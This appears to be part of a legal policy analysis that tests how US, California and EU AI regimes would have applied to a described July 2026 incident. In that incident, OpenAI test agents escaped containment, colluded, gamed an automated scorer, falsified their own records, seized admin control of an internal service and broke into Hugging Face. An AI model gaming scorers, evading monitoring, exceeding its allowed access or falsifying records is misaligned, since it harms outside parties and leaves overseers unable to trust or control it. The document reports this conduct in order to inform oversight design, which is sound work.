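| Nondelegation: *Consumers' Research* | Congress must set the policy and the boundaries | Open-ended rulemaking; binding IVO recommendations | List dangers and factors; make officials adopt IVO recommendations | How much an IVO may decide |
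| Presidential control: *Slaughter* | The President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will | An independent commission | Separate testing from enforcement; add an expiry date | Protection for investigators, inferior officers and civil servants |
| Civil jury: *Jarkesy*; *AT&T* | An agency can propose a fine if a jury can hear the case afresh before payment is compulsory | Fines imposed in-house | Sue in court, or copy the FCC's system | Whether fines for purely regulatory breaches need a jury |
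| Prior restraint: *Freedman*; *Junger* | Speech licensing needs a quick court decision; source code is protected, but its function matters | Release licences and halt orders | Target dangerous abilities; use short orders that a judge must extend | Whether weights or outputs are protected speech |
| Compelled speech: *Zauderer*; *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Facts are easier to require than opinions | Published frameworks and risk assessments | Ask for tests, results and safeguards | How this applies to catastrophic risk assessments |
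| Trade secrets: *Monsanto* | Breaking a promise of confidentiality can require compensation | Publishing assessments | State the disclosure rules before companies submit data | How much model data counts as a trade secret |
| Inspection: *Barlow's*; *Patel* | Most businesses can demand a warrant or a prior review | Surprise visits and constant access to records | Provide fast warrants and quick review of demands | Whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry |
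| Due process: *Barchi*; *Mallen*; *Ralls* | Emergency action can come first, but a prompt hearing and unclassified evidence must follow | Immediate halts and licence suspensions | Set hearing deadlines; give reasons and an evidence summary | How much delay is lawful for a widely used model |

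## Testing a design on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack is a useful test of a supervisory regime because it involved an unreleased model and harmed an outside company, but injured nobody. A drafter can check what each law or bill would have required of OpenAI, and whether any official could have intervened.

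### The attack and the first response

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, became public on 9 July, but the test agents ran without its usual safeguards.

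OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

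The main dates are:

- **27 June:** A security alert led OpenAI staff to the test. They found agents using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but decided not to stop the test.
- **5 July:** Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of that service. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
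- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, told Hugging Face and began containing them. It told the public the next day.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused systems or accounts belonging to customers of two other services.

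Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI itself, because the company excluded its response from the outside researchers' work.

Hugging Face referred the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to *Thinking Outside the Box* in the newsletter aicentral. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A Los Angeles Times columnist still complained in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that people were largely treating the attack as a mistake to learn from. California's lawsuit and the FTC's demands for documents came in the autumn.

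The comparison below takes existing laws as they stood in July and assumes that both bills were fully in force.

### Coverage before release

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that there was no federal AI framework. Only general federal laws such as the FTC Act therefore applied to OpenAI. The White House's voluntary reviews take place before a release, so they would probably not have covered a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

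California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the developer releases it. OpenAI says the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably passed that threshold.

The EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That would exclude the research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was selling it in Europe by then. European officials would therefore have had to work out which model carried out each part of the attack. OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the research model.

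### Who had to be told

No federal law aimed at frontier developers required OpenAI to report the attack. Under the other regimes, the deadline depends on when OpenAI knew enough for the reporting period to begin. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from that point, while SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act allow 15 days. The table shows the deadlines for four possible starting dates.

| What OpenAI staff had found | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
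|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| The test behind the security alert | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents with administrator control of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents as the likely attackers | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Only a report based on one of the first three findings could have reached officials before the attack. The FRONTIER Act has the best chance of producing one because it makes any "loss of control" reportable, even if nobody is hurt. In the U.S. House text, the reporting period begins when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. What the responders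 had found might still have been enough to begin the reporting period. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that agents still inside its own network had not escaped its control.

Because nobody was hurt, the attack would not have counted as a loss of control under SB 53. It might still have been reportable under another category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and that about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so California could argue that OpenAI had to report. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were too small to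 show a greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. If the code applied, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July.

None of these reports would have gone to Hugging Face. A warning in early July might have led it to replace exposed credentials before the agents used them, although OpenAI did not yet know which company the agents would attack.

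### Halts and penalties

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended, so an order based on the attack itself would have come too late to prevent it. Officials would have had to act on the earlier warnings.

Of the five regimes, only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets an official stop internal use, but the Commerce Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The known harm was far below the bill's thresholds for catastrophic risk. Commerce might have argued that agents able to break into a platform used by many software developers could go on to attack those developers' customers. That is plausible, but it would have been hard to show from what OpenAI knew in early July.

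Existing law offered less power to stop the testing. An export-control order like the one against Anthropic in June might have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the research model, but American staff could have gone on testing it. The FTC could have asked a judge for an injunction. SB 53 includes no power to order a halt, and the European Commission could not order a recall until 2 August.

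An order after 20 July might still have helped to check that the model stayed off. OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since found. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify compliance with an order.

No regime sets a fine for the attack itself. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have owed a penalty only if it had broken its own safety framework or failed to report a qualifying incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for late reporting would depend on when the reporting period began. If it began on 5 July and OpenAI had reported on 21 July, the day it told the public, the report would have been 13 days late and the maximum fine would have been $13 million. If the period began on 20 July, the same report would have been on time.

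### The gap in the Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast points to two possible gaps: the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties. The draft containing these limits is dated 13 July, before the public knew about OpenAI's role.

The third-party limit may not exclude unreleased models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company is covered if it operates a system that cost more than $100 million in computing, offers that system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. But the text defines a covered system only by its computing cost. OpenAI could therefore qualify through its older commercial models, and its duties could extend to an unreleased model that cost enough to train.

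A court might instead apply every condition to each model separately. On that reading, even GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt, because it was not yet on sale in 2025 and so earned nothing that year. Every new model would be exempt for at least its first calendar year on sale, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

The exclusion for testing is a more serious problem. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", so Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which has no such limit, and that its test was still running. OpenAI's reading seems stronger, because the word "other" suggests that Congress meant to exclude more than tests in controlled environments.

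In May, agents got onto the internet without permission during training runs, which are not obviously structured testing. Oddly, OpenAI might therefore have had to report that milder episode but not the attack on Hugging Face.

Some exclusion is sensible, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and officials don't need a report each time they succeed. But *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists learning from failures as one of the bill's aims. Congress could serve both purposes by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Anything that reached a system whose owner had not agreed to take part would then be a covered incident.

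### Adding containment to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add model containment language to the FRONTIER Act because of the attack and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

The bill needs something like this. As introduced, it requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and responds to critical incidents. It does not specifically require the developer to keep a running model inside its test environment, so a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still let its agents attack someone else.

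A list of required technical controls would soon be out of date, especially since the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. The supervisor would do better to require developers to keep models under test away from outsiders' systems unless the owners agree, to monitor the tests, and to stop a test when staff cannot quickly explain an alert. OpenAI has since adopted a version of the last rule, under which its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If staff had followed that rule on 27 June, they would have paused the test two weeks before the attack.

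The drawback would be more interrupted tests, including some that were safe. A strict duty could also punish a careful developer whose precautions failed because of an unknown flaw. To avoid this, Congress could require developers to report every escape but allow a fine only if the developer failed to take reasonable precautions or ignored a warning.

### Results for the five regimes

The "Text" rows give what each regime provides. The "Inference" rows apply it to the attack, and no court has tested these conclusions.

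| Regime | Basis | Covered before release? | Who had to be told? | Could anyone order a halt? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal law | Text | No statute specific to frontier models | No duty specific to frontier developers | Export controls, or an injunction sought by the FTC | Usually no fine for a first breach of the FTC Act |
| | Inference | Only OpenAI's general conduct | Probably nobody | Possible, but a poor fit for internal testing | Hacking charges unlikely without intent |
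| SB 53 | Text | Yes, above 10^26 operations | California's emergency office, within 15 days of a critical incident | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| | Inference | Probably | Perhaps, because agents falsified records | No | Only if OpenAI broke its framework or a reporting duty |
| EU AI Act | Text | Generally not during research and testing | AI Office, without undue delay | Restriction or recall from the market, from August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, from August 2026 |
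| | Inference | GPT-5.6 Sol perhaps; research model probably not | Perhaps, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in July | None in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Text | Yes, including internal use | Commerce, within 72 hours | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an order |
| | Inference | Probably | Yes, by 23 July at the latest | Doubtful on the evidence available | Depends on when the clock started |
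| AI Kill Switch Act | Text | Depends on computing cost, revenue and sales to others | Homeland Security, within 15 days | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
| | Inference | Disputed | Probably nobody, because of the testing exclusion | Probably not | Probably none for failing to report |

### What one attack cannot settle

The attack hurt no one physically, so it can't show how well these regimes would handle a pathogen or a mass-casualty cyberattack, where the Commerce Secretary would find it much easier to justify a halt. It also can't show how they would deal with a criminal misusing a public model, where containment during testing would not help.

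It also can't show what officials would have done with an early report. OpenAI's staff investigated in June and let the test continue, and an official with less information might have agreed with them.

Nobody can tell from one case how many reports a broad duty would produce. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If most of them counted as a loss of control, a small office might have missed a serious warning among the reports.

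The public also knows an unusual amount about this attack because OpenAI chose to publish a detailed report and invite outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from doing so again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A developer facing daily fines might share less voluntarily, so the supervisor would need the power to get the same records without the developer's cooperation.
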